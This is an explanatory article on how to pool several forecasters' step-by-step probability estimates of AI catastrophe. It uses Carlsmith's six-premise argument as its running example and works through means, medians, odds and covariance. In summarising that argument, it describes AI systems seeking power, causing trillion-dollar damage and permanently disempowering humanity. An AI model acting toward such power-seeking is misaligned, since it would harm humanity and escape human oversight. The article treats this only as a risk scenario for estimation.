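# Combining several forecasters' step-by-step estimates of AI risk

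## Step-by-step estimates of AI risk and ways to combine them

To make a step-by-step estimate of AI risk, a forecaster breaks a catastrophe into a series of events, assigns each event a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. Researchers use such estimates for outcomes that have no past cases to count. The best-known example is a permanent loss of human control over advanced AI systems. Each event is a step, the ordered list of steps is a chain, and a forecaster's probability that every step happens is that forecaster's total.

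One way to combine several people's estimates for the same chain of steps into a single group forecast is to average the answers at each step and multiply the averages. Another is to multiply each person's own answers and average the products. The two results often differ, sometimes by a large factor.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The multiplication rests on conditional probability, which is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. If P(A) is the probability of event A, and P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, then the probability that both happen is

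P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose a forecaster estimates a 20% chance of a severe storm tomorrow, and a 50% chance of a power cut if the storm comes. The estimated chance of both is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%.

The 50% applies only to stormy days. If the same forecaster sees a 5% chance of a power cut on a calm day, the overall chance of a power cut is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 14%. Multiplying the storm's 20% by this 14% would give a 2.8% chance of both a storm and a power cut, when the right answer is 10%. Multiplying the overall chances works only when the two events are independent, meaning that a storm doesn't change the chance of a power cut.

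For longer chains the same reasoning gives the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact even when the steps depend on each other, because the conditional probabilities account for that dependence. Estimating those probabilities is demanding, however, because at each step the forecaster has to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have come true and estimate the probability of the next step in that world.

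### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard step-by-step estimate in this field comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the argument that AI systems could take power from humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He set the deadline at 2070 so that many readers could expect to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

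Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve its objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain by holding power over people and its environment. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any objective, an APS system whose objectives have gone wrong would have a reason to seek power.

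His six premises, in plain words, form the steps of the chain. The last column below multiplies the probabilities down to that row.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability, given all earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
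| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. The two steps that lower the total most are the difficulty of building safe systems and the growth of serious failures into full disempowerment, each of which he put at 40%. For the second, he reasoned that a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from humanity losing control altogether, and that the world might correct course before then.

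Carlsmith's 65% for trillion-dollar failures is conditional on the earlier steps in the chain. Those steps suppose that the incentives to build are strong and that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He expected market pressure, regulation and early warnings to hold back failures on that scale, but he judged serious failures much more likely under those conditions.

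The argument remains a common reference point. Thorstad (2026) calls it a leading formulation of the case for AI risk in a critique of that case, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims, and notes that Carlsmith conditions each one on those before it. The unconditional wording suits disputing the premises one at a time, but calculating a total requires the conditional version, for the same reason that the storm's 20% could not be combined with the overall 14%.

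Carlsmith raised his total from 5% to above 10% in a March 2022 talk, which he published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He had become more worried about the four steps from incentives to disempowerment in particular, though he had not settled on new figures for them. He repeated the revised total in a note he added to the report in May 2022.

Carlsmith had never treated his original estimate as firm. When he entered low-end and high-end values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also listed problems with the method. When judging a later step, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, in which case adding steps lowers the total without good reason.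 And a catastrophe could happen in a way the steps don't cover, so their product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He would have added a percentage point or two for this.

As a partial check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. The check is weak, as he acknowledged, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps. A shorter chain also isn't automatically more reliable, since combining several requirements into one step can hide how many things have to happen.

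### Why ask several people

Carlsmith's figures are one person's judgement, and informed people's estimates differ enormously. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith said that the disagreement among reviewers of his report disturbed him and that he took it into account only "hazily". A reader who relied on one forecaster would get a number that depended mostly on the choice of forecaster.

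Asking more than one person can also have a statistical benefit, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when averaged. Suppose two people guess that a 100-metre bridge is 90 and 120 metres long. Their errors average 15 metres, but the average of their guesses is 105, which is off by only 5. If they had guessed 110 and 120, both too high, the average guess would be off by 15 metres, the same as their average error. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting theory and practice, gives this cancellation as one reason to combine experts' estimates. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that few elaborate schemes beat a simple average with equal weights.

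Averaging is harder to justify for probabilities. *Forecasting* warns that as a crowd becomes more diverse, its average probability tends to become underconfident, meaning less extreme than the crowd's combined information justifies. Most of the evidence for averaging also comes from forecasts that people could later check against the outcome, which nobody can yet do for human disempowerment by 2070. So the case for consulting several people about AI risk is good, but it does not settle how to combine their estimates.

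*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure from the organisation SaferAI for estimating harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The modeller splits a scenario into measurable steps and asks a panel of experts to estimate them, because there are few past incidents to count.

Pooling means turning several people's probabilities for one event into a single group probability. The choice of pooling rule, such as the mean or the median, can greatly change the result even for a single question with no steps. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%.

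### Four ways to pool a pair of probabilities

Two forecasts are enough to define the common rules for combining them. In *aggregating forecasts*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%.

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters: (80% + 99%) / 2 = 89.5%. A weighted mean can count some forecasters more than others. Both are forms of linear pooling.

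The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With two forecasters, the median is by convention the midpoint of their answers, which is again 89.5%. If a third forecaster, Carol, says 30%, the median is 80%, while the arithmetic mean drops to about 70%.

The geometric mean of n probabilities is the nth root of their product. For Alice and Bob, it is √(0.80 × 0.99), or about 89.0%.

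The geometric mean of odds applies the same operation to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so Alice's 80% becomes 4 to 1 and Bob's 99% becomes 99 to 1. The geometric mean of 4 and 99 is √396, or about 19.9. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 19.9 / 20.9, or about 95.2%.

If we also apply each rule to the chance of no rain, which is 20% for Alice and 1% for Bob, we find a defect in one of the rules.

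| Rule | Rain | No rain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 89.5% | 10.5% | 100% |
| Median | 89.5% | 10.5% | 100% |
| Geometric mean | 89.0% | 4.5% | 93.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 95.2% | 4.8% | 100% |

The chances of rain and of no rain should add up to 100%. With the plain geometric mean they add up to only 93.5%, so the group's forecast depends on whether the question was about rain or about dry weather. Dividing both chances by their sum fixes this. The chance of rain becomes 89.0 / 93.5, or 95.2%, which is exactly what the geometric mean of odds gives.

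Many estimates of AI catastrophe are small probabilities, closer to those in the "no rain" column than the "rain" column. In the "no rain" column, the arithmetic mean of 20% and 1% is more than twice their geometric mean of odds.

### Two orders of calculation

With a chain, the person doing the pooling has to choose an order of operations as well as a rule.

Pool-then-multiply combines the forecasters' probabilities at each step, then multiplies the combined probabilities. In Carlsmith's six-step chain, this would mean pooling everyone's probability that APS systems become possible, then everyone's probability of strong incentives, and so on, before multiplying the six pooled figures.

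Multiply-then-pool works through one person at a time. It multiplies each forecaster's six answers into a total, and then pools the totals.

A small case with two steps and two forecasters is enough to produce a disagreement. Dana answers 80% and 50%, for a total of 40%. Erik answers 20% and 10%, for a total of 2%. With the arithmetic mean throughout:

- pool-then-multiply averages the first step to 50% and the second to 30%, and gives 0.50 × 0.30 = 15%;
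- multiply-then-pool averages 40% and 2%, and gives 21%.

Both pool-then-multiply and multiply-then-pool are in use. Pool-then-multiply requires only the group's figure for each step, so anyone with a published table of averages or medians can do it. Multiply-then-pool requires each person's full set of answers, or a total that each person has stated directly.

SaferAI worked expert by expert when it applied its method to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts about one attack scenario. The experts gave ranges for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. For each expert, the researchers drew random values for all of these factors together, calculated the resulting harm, and only then mixed the results across experts. This is multiply-then-pool,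 except that the inputs are ranges and the result is an amount of money rather than a probability.

The gap can be wide on Carlsmith's own chain. A panel of superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-range questions, estimated both the steps and the total. Their median estimates for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for the total was 1%, as Carlsmith noted in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

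Dana and Erik got 15% and 21% from the same four answers, using the same kind of average, and neither miscalculated. Which figure, if either, is the group's forecast?

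## Why the order of averaging and multiplying matters

The difference between Dana and Erik's figures of 15% and 21% comes entirely from the covariance across forecasters, which measures whether people who answer high on one step also answer high on another. Two forecasters with more extreme views make the arithmetic easier to follow. Every average below is an arithmetic mean, since medians and averages of odds behave differently.

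### Ann and Ben

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. Ann gives the first step a probability of 0.9, and the second step 0.9 if the first happens. Ben gives 0.1 for each.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Averaging the forecasters' estimates for each of the two steps and then multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying each forecaster's own estimates first and then averaging the two products gives 0.41, which is 0.16 higher.

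Another way to reach the 0.25 is to let a different person supply each step and list every combination.

| Step 1 from | Step 2 from | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 0.81 |
| Ann | Ben | 0.09 |
| Ben | Ann | 0.09 |
| Ben | Ben | 0.01 |

These four products average exactly 0.25. Pool-then-multiply therefore gives the average total of four forecasters: Ann, Ben, and two hypothetical forecasters who each take one step's estimate from Ann and the other from Ben. Multiply-then-pool averages only Ann's and Ben's own totals.

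If Ann and Ben swap their second answers, Ann gives 0.9 and 0.1, and Ben gives 0.1 and 0.9. The step averages are still 0.5 and 0.5, so pool-then-multiply still gives 0.25. But each person's total is now 0.09, so multiply-then-pool gives 0.09, which is 0.16 lower than pool-then-multiply instead of 0.16 higher.

In the swapped case, Ann and Ben both put the risk at 9%, but pool-then-multiply returns 25%. This violates a condition that many people would want a pooling method to meet, according to Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine opinions: if everyone gives an event the same probability, so should the group. Elkin and Pettigrew allow for exceptions when people hold different private evidence, because pieces of evidence that point one way separately can point the other way together. Here, the increase to 25% comes only from the two hybrids, with totals of 0.81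 and 0.01, and not from any such evidence.

### The covariance identity

Write a for a forecaster's answer on the first step and b for the same forecaster's answer on the second. A bar marks an average across forecasters. Then

average of (a × b) = ā × b̄ + Cov(a, b)

where Cov(a, b), the covariance, is the average across forecasters of (a − ā) × (b − b̄). The left side is multiply-then-pool, and ā × b̄ is pool-then-multiply, so the covariance is the gap between them.

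The proof takes one line of algebra. Write each answer as the group average plus a deviation, so that a = ā + d and b = b̄ + e. Multiplying out gives

a × b = ā × b̄ + ā × e + b̄ × d + d × e

Deviations from an average average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear when we average across forecasters. This leaves ā × b̄ plus the average of d × e, which is the covariance.

Ann's two answers are each 0.4 above the group average, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Ben's are each 0.4 below, and (−0.4) × (−0.4) is also 0.16. The covariance is the average of these products, 0.16. After the swap, each person is 0.4 above average on one step and 0.4 below on the other, so both products are −0.16. Dana and Erik each differ from their average by 0.3 on one step and 0.2 on the other, in the same direction on both, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This is the difference of six percentage points between 15%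 and 21%.

A spreadsheet will reproduce this result if its covariance function divides by the number of forecasters. The other common version divides by one less than that number, which for two people would double the result to 0.32.

The identity also shows that the order makes no difference when the covariance is zero. This happens if everybody agrees on either step, however much they disagree on the other, because all the deviations on the agreed step are zero. It also happens if people disagree on both steps but their disagreements are unrelated. For example, if the two hybrids in the table were real people, the group would have four members. Half would be high on the first step, and half of those would be high on the second, so both orders would give 0.25.

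A gap therefore appears only when forecasters disagree on both steps and those who give high answers on one step tend to give high answers, or low ones, on the other. The covariance is the correlation between the two sets of answers multiplied by the spread of answers on each step.

The order can change the result by a large proportion even when the gap in percentage points is small. If one forecaster gives 0.2 for each of two steps and another gives 0.02 for each, averaging the forecasts for each step and then multiplying gives 1.2%. Multiplying each forecaster's estimates first and then averaging the products gives 2.0%, which is less than one percentage point higher but two-thirds larger.

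Researchers in other fields have described the pattern that makes the covariance positive. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Soares, Sharples and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies that asked experts for uncertain inputs to models of medical treatments. It notes that some experts may tend to give higher values than others "across the board", which would link otherwise unrelated quantities, but it does not measure how often this happens. Seven of the 21 studies discussed dependence between quantities, and three of those seven did nothing about it.

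### Longer chains

With three steps, the average total is the product of the three averages plus four corrections:

average of (a × b × c) = ā × b̄ × c̄ + ā × Cov(b, c) + b̄ × Cov(a, c) + c̄ × Cov(a, b) + average of (d × e × f)

Here f is the deviation on the third step. Each pair of steps contributes its covariance, multiplied by the average answer on the remaining step. The last term captures any pattern involving all three steps at once.

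Suppose Ann gives 0.9 to each of three steps and Ben gives 0.1 to each. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 0.5³ = 0.125. Multiplying each person's estimates first gives 0.729 for Ann and 0.001 for Ben, which average to 0.365. The difference of 0.24 arises because Ann is above the average on every step and Ben is below it. Each of the three pairs of steps adds 0.08, which is the covariance of the two steps' estimates (0.16) times the average estimate for the remaining step (0.5). The term for all three steps together is zero, because Ann's deviations from the average multiply to 0.4³ and Ben's to (−0.4)³, which cancel.

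The number of corrections grows quickly, because every group of two or more steps contributes one. A six-step chain like Carlsmith's has 57. It is easier to add one step at a time and keep each forecaster's running product, meaning the product of that person's answers so far. At each new step,

new average running product = old average running product × average answer on the new step + Cov(old running product, answer on the new step)

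When forecasters' estimates for different steps have positive covariance, the average of their totals is higher than the result of averaging each step first and then multiplying, and negative covariance makes it lower. In a long chain, the covariance may be positive at some steps and negative at others, so the effects can partly cancel.

When the same people give high estimates at every step, the corrections add up. If Ann gives 90% at each of six steps and Ben gives 10%, Ann's total is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and Ben's is one in a million. Multiplying each person's estimates and then averaging the totals gives about 26.6%. Averaging the estimates at each step and then multiplying gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, which is about 17 times smaller.

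More careful averaging of each step cannot close this gap, because the same step averages are consistent with many different average totals. Suppose a report publishes only the average for each of six steps, and each average is 0.5. If half the forecasters gave 1 on every step and the other half gave 0, the average total would be 50%. If every forecaster gave 0 on at least one step, which is possible with the same averages, the average total would be 0%. Any value in between is also possible, including the 1.6% from multiplying the averages.

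### The group's conditional probability

Multiply-then-pool implies a definite group probability for every step, even though it ends with a single average total. These probabilities come from averaging the forecasters' joint distributions. A forecaster's joint distribution consists of their probabilities for every combination of steps happening or not.

This also requires assuming that Ann gives the second event a probability of 0.9 whether or not the first event happens, and that Ben gives it 0.1 in both cases.

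| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Only the first happens | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only the second happens | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Neither happens | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

In the averaged distribution, both events happen with probability 0.41, and the first happens without the second with probability 0.09. The first event therefore has probability 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.5, the same as the plain average of 0.9 and 0.1. The group's probability for the second event, given the first, is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82.

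The plain average of Ann's and Ben's second answers is 0.5. The 0.82 is also an average of those two answers, but with unequal weights. With equal starting weights, the general formula for two steps is

group's P(step 2, given step 1) = sum of (a × b) / sum of a

where the sums run over forecasters. Each person's second answer counts in proportion to the probability which that person gave to the first step. Ann gave it 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.1, so Ann's second answer receives 90% of the weight and Ben's receives 10%. The result is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

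In a longer chain, the weight on a person's answer at any step is proportional to that person's probability of reaching the step, which is the product of their earlier answers. If the forecasters started with unequal weights, this product is multiplied by the person's starting weight. Ann's and Ben's weights change over a six-step chain as follows.

| Step | Ann's share of the weight | Group's probability for the step | Running product |
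|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.820 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.890 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 99.86% | 0.899 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 0.900 | 0.295 |
| 6 | 99.998% | 0.900 | 0.266 |

The last running product, 26.6%, equals the average of Ann's and Ben's totals. This is true of any group, because the numerator at each step is the denominator at the next, so everything cancels except the average total. A panel that averages totals can therefore still publish figures for each step that multiply to the published total, as long as it weights them by reach. Plain averages will usually give a different product.

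The table also shows that Ben's answer on the sixth step barely affects the average total. If he raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the average total would rise by about four parts in a million, whereas the pool-then-multiply result would rise from 1.6% to 2.8%. But if Ann cut her sixth answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the average total would fall from 26.6% to about 3%. An average of totals thus depends heavily on whether the most worried forecasters have judged the late steps well.

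### Shifting weight as a form of updating

It seems reasonable for Ben to lose his say on the later steps, because his answers there are about a situation he considers very unlikely. If that situation came about, it would suggest that his view of the subject was mistaken.

Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with a horse race. Daniel and Fang are equally expert, so a group forecast gives them equal weight. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse named Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When they learn that Sugar won, both revise their forecasts for today's race, but there is now reason to trust Daniel more than Fang because his prediction was better. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Howard Raiffa (1968) for calculating the new weights. If the group's opinion is a weighted average both before and after the news, and the group updates on the news in the standard way,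 then each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they had given to the news.

Raiffa's rule for the new weights is the reach-weighted formula, with the first step in the place of the newspaper. Start with equal confidence in Ann's view and in Ben's. Ann's view made the first step 90% likely and Ben's made it 10% likely. By Bayes' rule, if the first step happens, the confidence in Ann's view rises to

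0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the probability of the second step becomes 0.82, as before.

The conditional probability of the second step in a chain about AI is the probability one should adopt on learning only that the first step had happened. This holds even though the forecasters have only supposed that the first step happens. So someone who would trust Ann more after seeing the first step happen should also give her more weight when assuming that it happens.

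Equal weights at both steps are consistent with learning only in special cases, such as when everyone gives the first step the same probability, so that its occurrence would not favour any forecaster, or when everyone agrees on the second step, so that the weights make no difference. For a group of two, these are also the cases in which the covariance is zero.

The argument assumes that the average represents uncertainty about which forecaster is right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out what would have to be true for each of several pooling rules to give the right answer. According to the paper, averaging is correct when one of several alternatives applies and the uncertainty is about which one, for example which expert or model is right. In this reading, the 0.41 means that there is a 50% chance that Ann's view is right, in which case the risk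 is 0.81, and a 50% chance that Ben's is right, in which case it is 0.01.

Pool-then-multiply applies the same reading separately at each step, as if someone tossed a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Ben was right about the first step, then tossed it again for the second. The second toss is hard to justify when opinions come from a worldview, meaning a set of background beliefs that drives a person's answers on several steps. If Ann is right about the first step because she is right about how fast AI will advance, she is more likely to be right about anything else that depends on that speed. The second toss makes more sense if much of the disagreement comes from independent errors in each answer.

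### Correlation created by disagreement

Ann and Ben each treat the two events as independent. Ann's probability for the second event is 0.9 whether or not the first happens, and Ben's is always 0.1. But the events are strongly linked in their averaged distribution. The second event has a probability of 0.5 overall, 0.82 if the first happens, and 0.18 if it does not.

A bent coin shows why this is reasonable. Ann believes the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and Ben believes it does so 10% of the time. Both think that one toss has no effect on the next. A bystander who doesn't know which of them is right should give heads a probability of 50% on the first toss. If it comes up heads, the bystander has good evidence that Ann is right and should now give heads a probability of 82% on the second toss. The probability of two heads in a row is therefore 41%.

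The first toss changed what the bystander could infer about the coin, though not the coin itself, so the two tosses are dependent in the bystander's probabilities. Multiplying the averages, 0.5 × 0.5, gives 25%, which would be right for an ordinary fair coin, but neither Ann nor Ben believes that the coin is fair. Multiplying averaged steps in a chain makes the same mistake of leaving out the correlation that the forecasters' disagreement creates.

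The effect also occurs with moderate probabilities. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) give an example in which one person assigns two independent events probabilities of 0.5 each, and another assigns them 0.8 and 0.6. Averaging first gives 0.65 and 0.55, which multiply to 0.3575, but multiplying each person's probabilities first and then averaging gives 0.365. The gap of 0.0075 is again the covariance, and it is small because the two people nearly agree about the second event. Pennock and Wellman trace the observation to the statistician Udny Yule in 1903.

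Some theorists count this as a defect of averaging because they think a group should keep any independence its members agree on. That requirement seems wrong for the bent coin. Ann, Ben and the bystander all agree that the tosses are independent once the coin's bias is known, but the bystander doesn't know the bias.

### Reordering and merging steps

The result of pool-then-multiply also depends on how the analyst arranges the chain. For a single coherent forecaster, the arrangement doesn't affect the total, because the probability that events A and B both happen equals both P(A) × P(B, given A) and P(B) × P(A, given B). Pennock and Wellman construct an example with two forecasters in which these two products differ after each factor is averaged.

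| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B, given A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| A, given B | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Both A and B | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Pool-then-multiply gives 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 when the chain starts from A and about 0.33 when it starts from B, even though neither forecaster has changed any opinion. Multiply-then-pool gives 0.36 in both cases, because each forecaster's product is the same whichever event comes first. Pool-then-multiply falls short of 0.36 by the covariance, which is 0.06 when the chain starts from A and about 0.03 when it starts from B.

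The steps in an argument like Carlsmith's have a natural order, since AI systems have to exist before anyone can deploy them, but the analyst has more freedom in choosing the number of steps. Carlsmith rewrote his six steps as three. Combining two steps into one leaves a coherent forecaster's total unchanged, but it can change the result of pool-then-multiply. In the three-step chain where Ann gives 0.9 for each step and Ben gives 0.1, pool-then-multiply gives 0.125. If the analyst merges the first two steps, Ann's answer on the merged step is 0.81 and Ben's is 0.01. The average is 0.41, and multiplying by 0.5 for the remaining step gives 0.205. Merging all three steps gives 0.365, the same result as multiplying first and then averaging, because there are no steps left to multiply after pooling.

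An analyst can average the forecasters' estimates for each step and then multiply the averages. If forecasters who are high on one step tend to be high on the others, the analyst can lower the result by dividing the chain into more steps. This is separate from the problem Carlsmith raised, that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. That reluctance distorts each person's total, whereas the effect of averaging before multiplying occurs even when every person's estimates are coherent.

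### What "keeping internal correlations" means

Multiply-then-pool has the advantage of keeping each forecaster's internal correlations, meaning their view of how the steps are related. Forecasters don't supply these correlations separately, since their conditional answers already reflect them. Carlsmith's 65% for trillion-dollar failures, for instance, already included whatever effect he expected from safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones.

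A conditional answer is therefore meaningful only alongside the same person's earlier answers. Two more invented forecasters, Fay and Gus, illustrate this for those two steps. Fay thinks that building safe systems will probably be manageable, and gives only a 10% chance that it will be much harder. If it does prove much harder, she reasons, something must have gone badly wrong, so she gives trillion-dollar failures an 80% chance in that case. Gus gives a 90% chance that it will be much harder. He regards that difficulty as normal and expects companies and governments to anticipate it, so he gives trillion-dollar failures a 40% chance in that case.

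Fay's total for the two steps is 8% and Gus's is 36%, for an average of 22%. Pool-then-multiply averages the first answers to 50% and the second answers to 60%, which gives 30%. This is higher because it combines Fay's 80%, which she meant for an unlikely and especially bad situation, with the group's 50% probability that the situation arises. Weighting by reach avoids this by giving Fay's 80% a tenth of the weight and Gus's 40% the rest. The group's second step is then 44%, and 50% × 44% = 22%, the same as the average of the two totals.

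The example also gives a reason why the covariance could be negative in practice. People who find a step unlikely may imagine that it would happen only in an extreme world, and so give high probabilities to the steps that follow. A general tendency towards optimism or pessimism pushes the covariance towards positive values. Determining which effect is stronger on a given panel requires the individual answers.

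Multiplying each person's estimates together before averaging does not correct anyone's mistakes. If Fay had failed to imagine the difficult world and had answered the second question for the world she expects, her total would be wrong, and averaging it with Gus's would carry part of the error into the group's figure. The procedure only ensures that the group's figure is an average of totals that the forecasters hold, or at least that their answers imply.

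Analysts who build risk models have used both orders. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain quantities with probabilities attached to each. It merges the experts' opinions about each quantity into one distribution before entering it into the network, so the network does not record which expert gave a high answer on which quantity. Murray and colleagues, working on the same kind of risk, kept each expert's answers together, so the result still reflects when one expert gave high answers on several factors.

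In health economics, Soares and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed generally pooled the experts' inputs before running the model. In one exception, a study of heart failure, the researchers ran the model separately with each expert's answers and averaged the outputs. This method is not possible when no expert answers every question. In another of the studies, geneticists estimated the accuracy of a genetic test and cardiologists estimated how the disease would progress, so there were no individual outputs to average.

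## How means, medians and odds change the result

Changing the kind of average can reverse the effect of the order in which estimates are multiplied and pooled. When the same forecasters give high estimates for every step, multiplying each forecaster's estimates before pooling gives a higher result than pooling each step first if the average is an arithmetic mean, but a lower result if it is the geometric mean of odds.

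### Aida and Bjorn

In an online discussion of a survey about Carlsmith's six steps, one participant invented two extreme forecasters. Aida gives each step 10%, so her overall probability is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is about 94%.

| Rule | Pool-then-multiply | Multiply-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.6% | 47% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.1% | 0.1% |

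The arithmetic means behave as expected from the covariance identity. If one forecaster gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%, the average for each step is 54.5%, and multiplying the six averages gives 2.6%. Multiplying each forecaster's own estimates first and then averaging the two totals gives 47%.

In odds, Aida's 10% for each step is 1 to 9 and Bjorn's 99% is 99 to 1. Their geometric mean is √(1/9 × 99) = √11, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 76.8%. Multiplying six such steps gives about 21%. If we instead combine their totals for all six steps, Aida's odds are about one to a million and Bjorn's about 16 to 1, and their geometric mean is about 0.004 to 1, or 0.4%.

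The original comment contrasted 47% with 0.4%, and attributed the 0.4% to either taking a geometric mean or splitting the problem into stages. Only the first method gives 0.4%, which is the geometric mean of odds for the two totals. Averaging each stage separately gives 2.6% or 21%, depending on the averaging rule.

The reversal also occurs with less extreme forecasters. Dana and Erik's answers gave 15% when pooled first and 21% when multiplied first. With the geometric mean of odds, the same answers give 12.5% when pooled first and 10.4% when multiplied first.

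### Why the plain geometric mean ignores the order

The geometric mean of probabilities gives the same result in either order for any group and any chain. If a₁ to aₙ are the answers of n forecasters on one step and b₁ to bₙ are their answers on the next, then

ⁿ√(a₁b₁ × a₂b₂ × … × aₙbₙ) = ⁿ√(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) × ⁿ√(b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ)

The left side multiplies each forecaster's estimates and then pools the results, while the right side pools the estimates for each step and then multiplies. The two sides are equal because we can multiply factors in any order, and the root of a product is the product of the roots. The same holds with more steps, which only add more factors.

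This would make the geometric mean an attractive rule for chains, but it treats an event and its negation differently, as it did with Alice and Bob's forecasts of rain. The geometric mean of Aida and Bjorn's probabilities of no catastrophe is 24%, which implies a risk of 76%, but the geometric mean of their probabilities of catastrophe is 0.1%.

Rescaling the geometric means so that they add up to 1 turns the rule into the geometric mean of odds and makes the order of pooling and multiplying matter again. On a single step, the geometric means are 0.315 for the step happening and 0.095 for it not happening. Dividing 0.315 by their sum, 0.41, raises it to 0.77. Pool-then-multiply makes this correction at each of the six steps, which multiplies the original 0.1% by about 212. Multiply-then-pool makes one correction at the end, which multiplies the 0.1% by about four.

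### Medians

For Aida and Bjorn, the median gives the same 2.6% and 47% as the arithmetic mean, but with three or more forecasters the median and mean can differ. Each panel below has three people and two steps, and the answers on each step are 90%, 50% and 10%. The panels differ only in which first-step answer is paired with which second-step answer.

| Panel | Each person's two answers | Totals | Mean total | Median total |
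|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% and 90%; 50% and 50%; 10% and 10% | 81%, 25%, 1% | 35.7% | 25% |
| B | 90% and 50%; 50% and 90%; 10% and 10% | 45%, 45%, 1% | 30.3% | 45% |
| C | 90% and 90%; 50% and 10%; 10% and 50% | 81%, 5%, 5% | 30.3% | 5% |

Pool-then-multiply gives 25% for every panel, whether we use means or medians. The median total is 25% in panel A, higher in panel B and lower in panel C.

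Panel A has the largest covariance, but its medians show no gap. Each person has the same rank on both steps, so the middle person's estimates give the median for each step and the median total. Panels B and C have the same covariance, but their medians move in opposite directions. Two of the three people are at or above the median on both steps in panel B, while two are at or below it on both steps in panel C.

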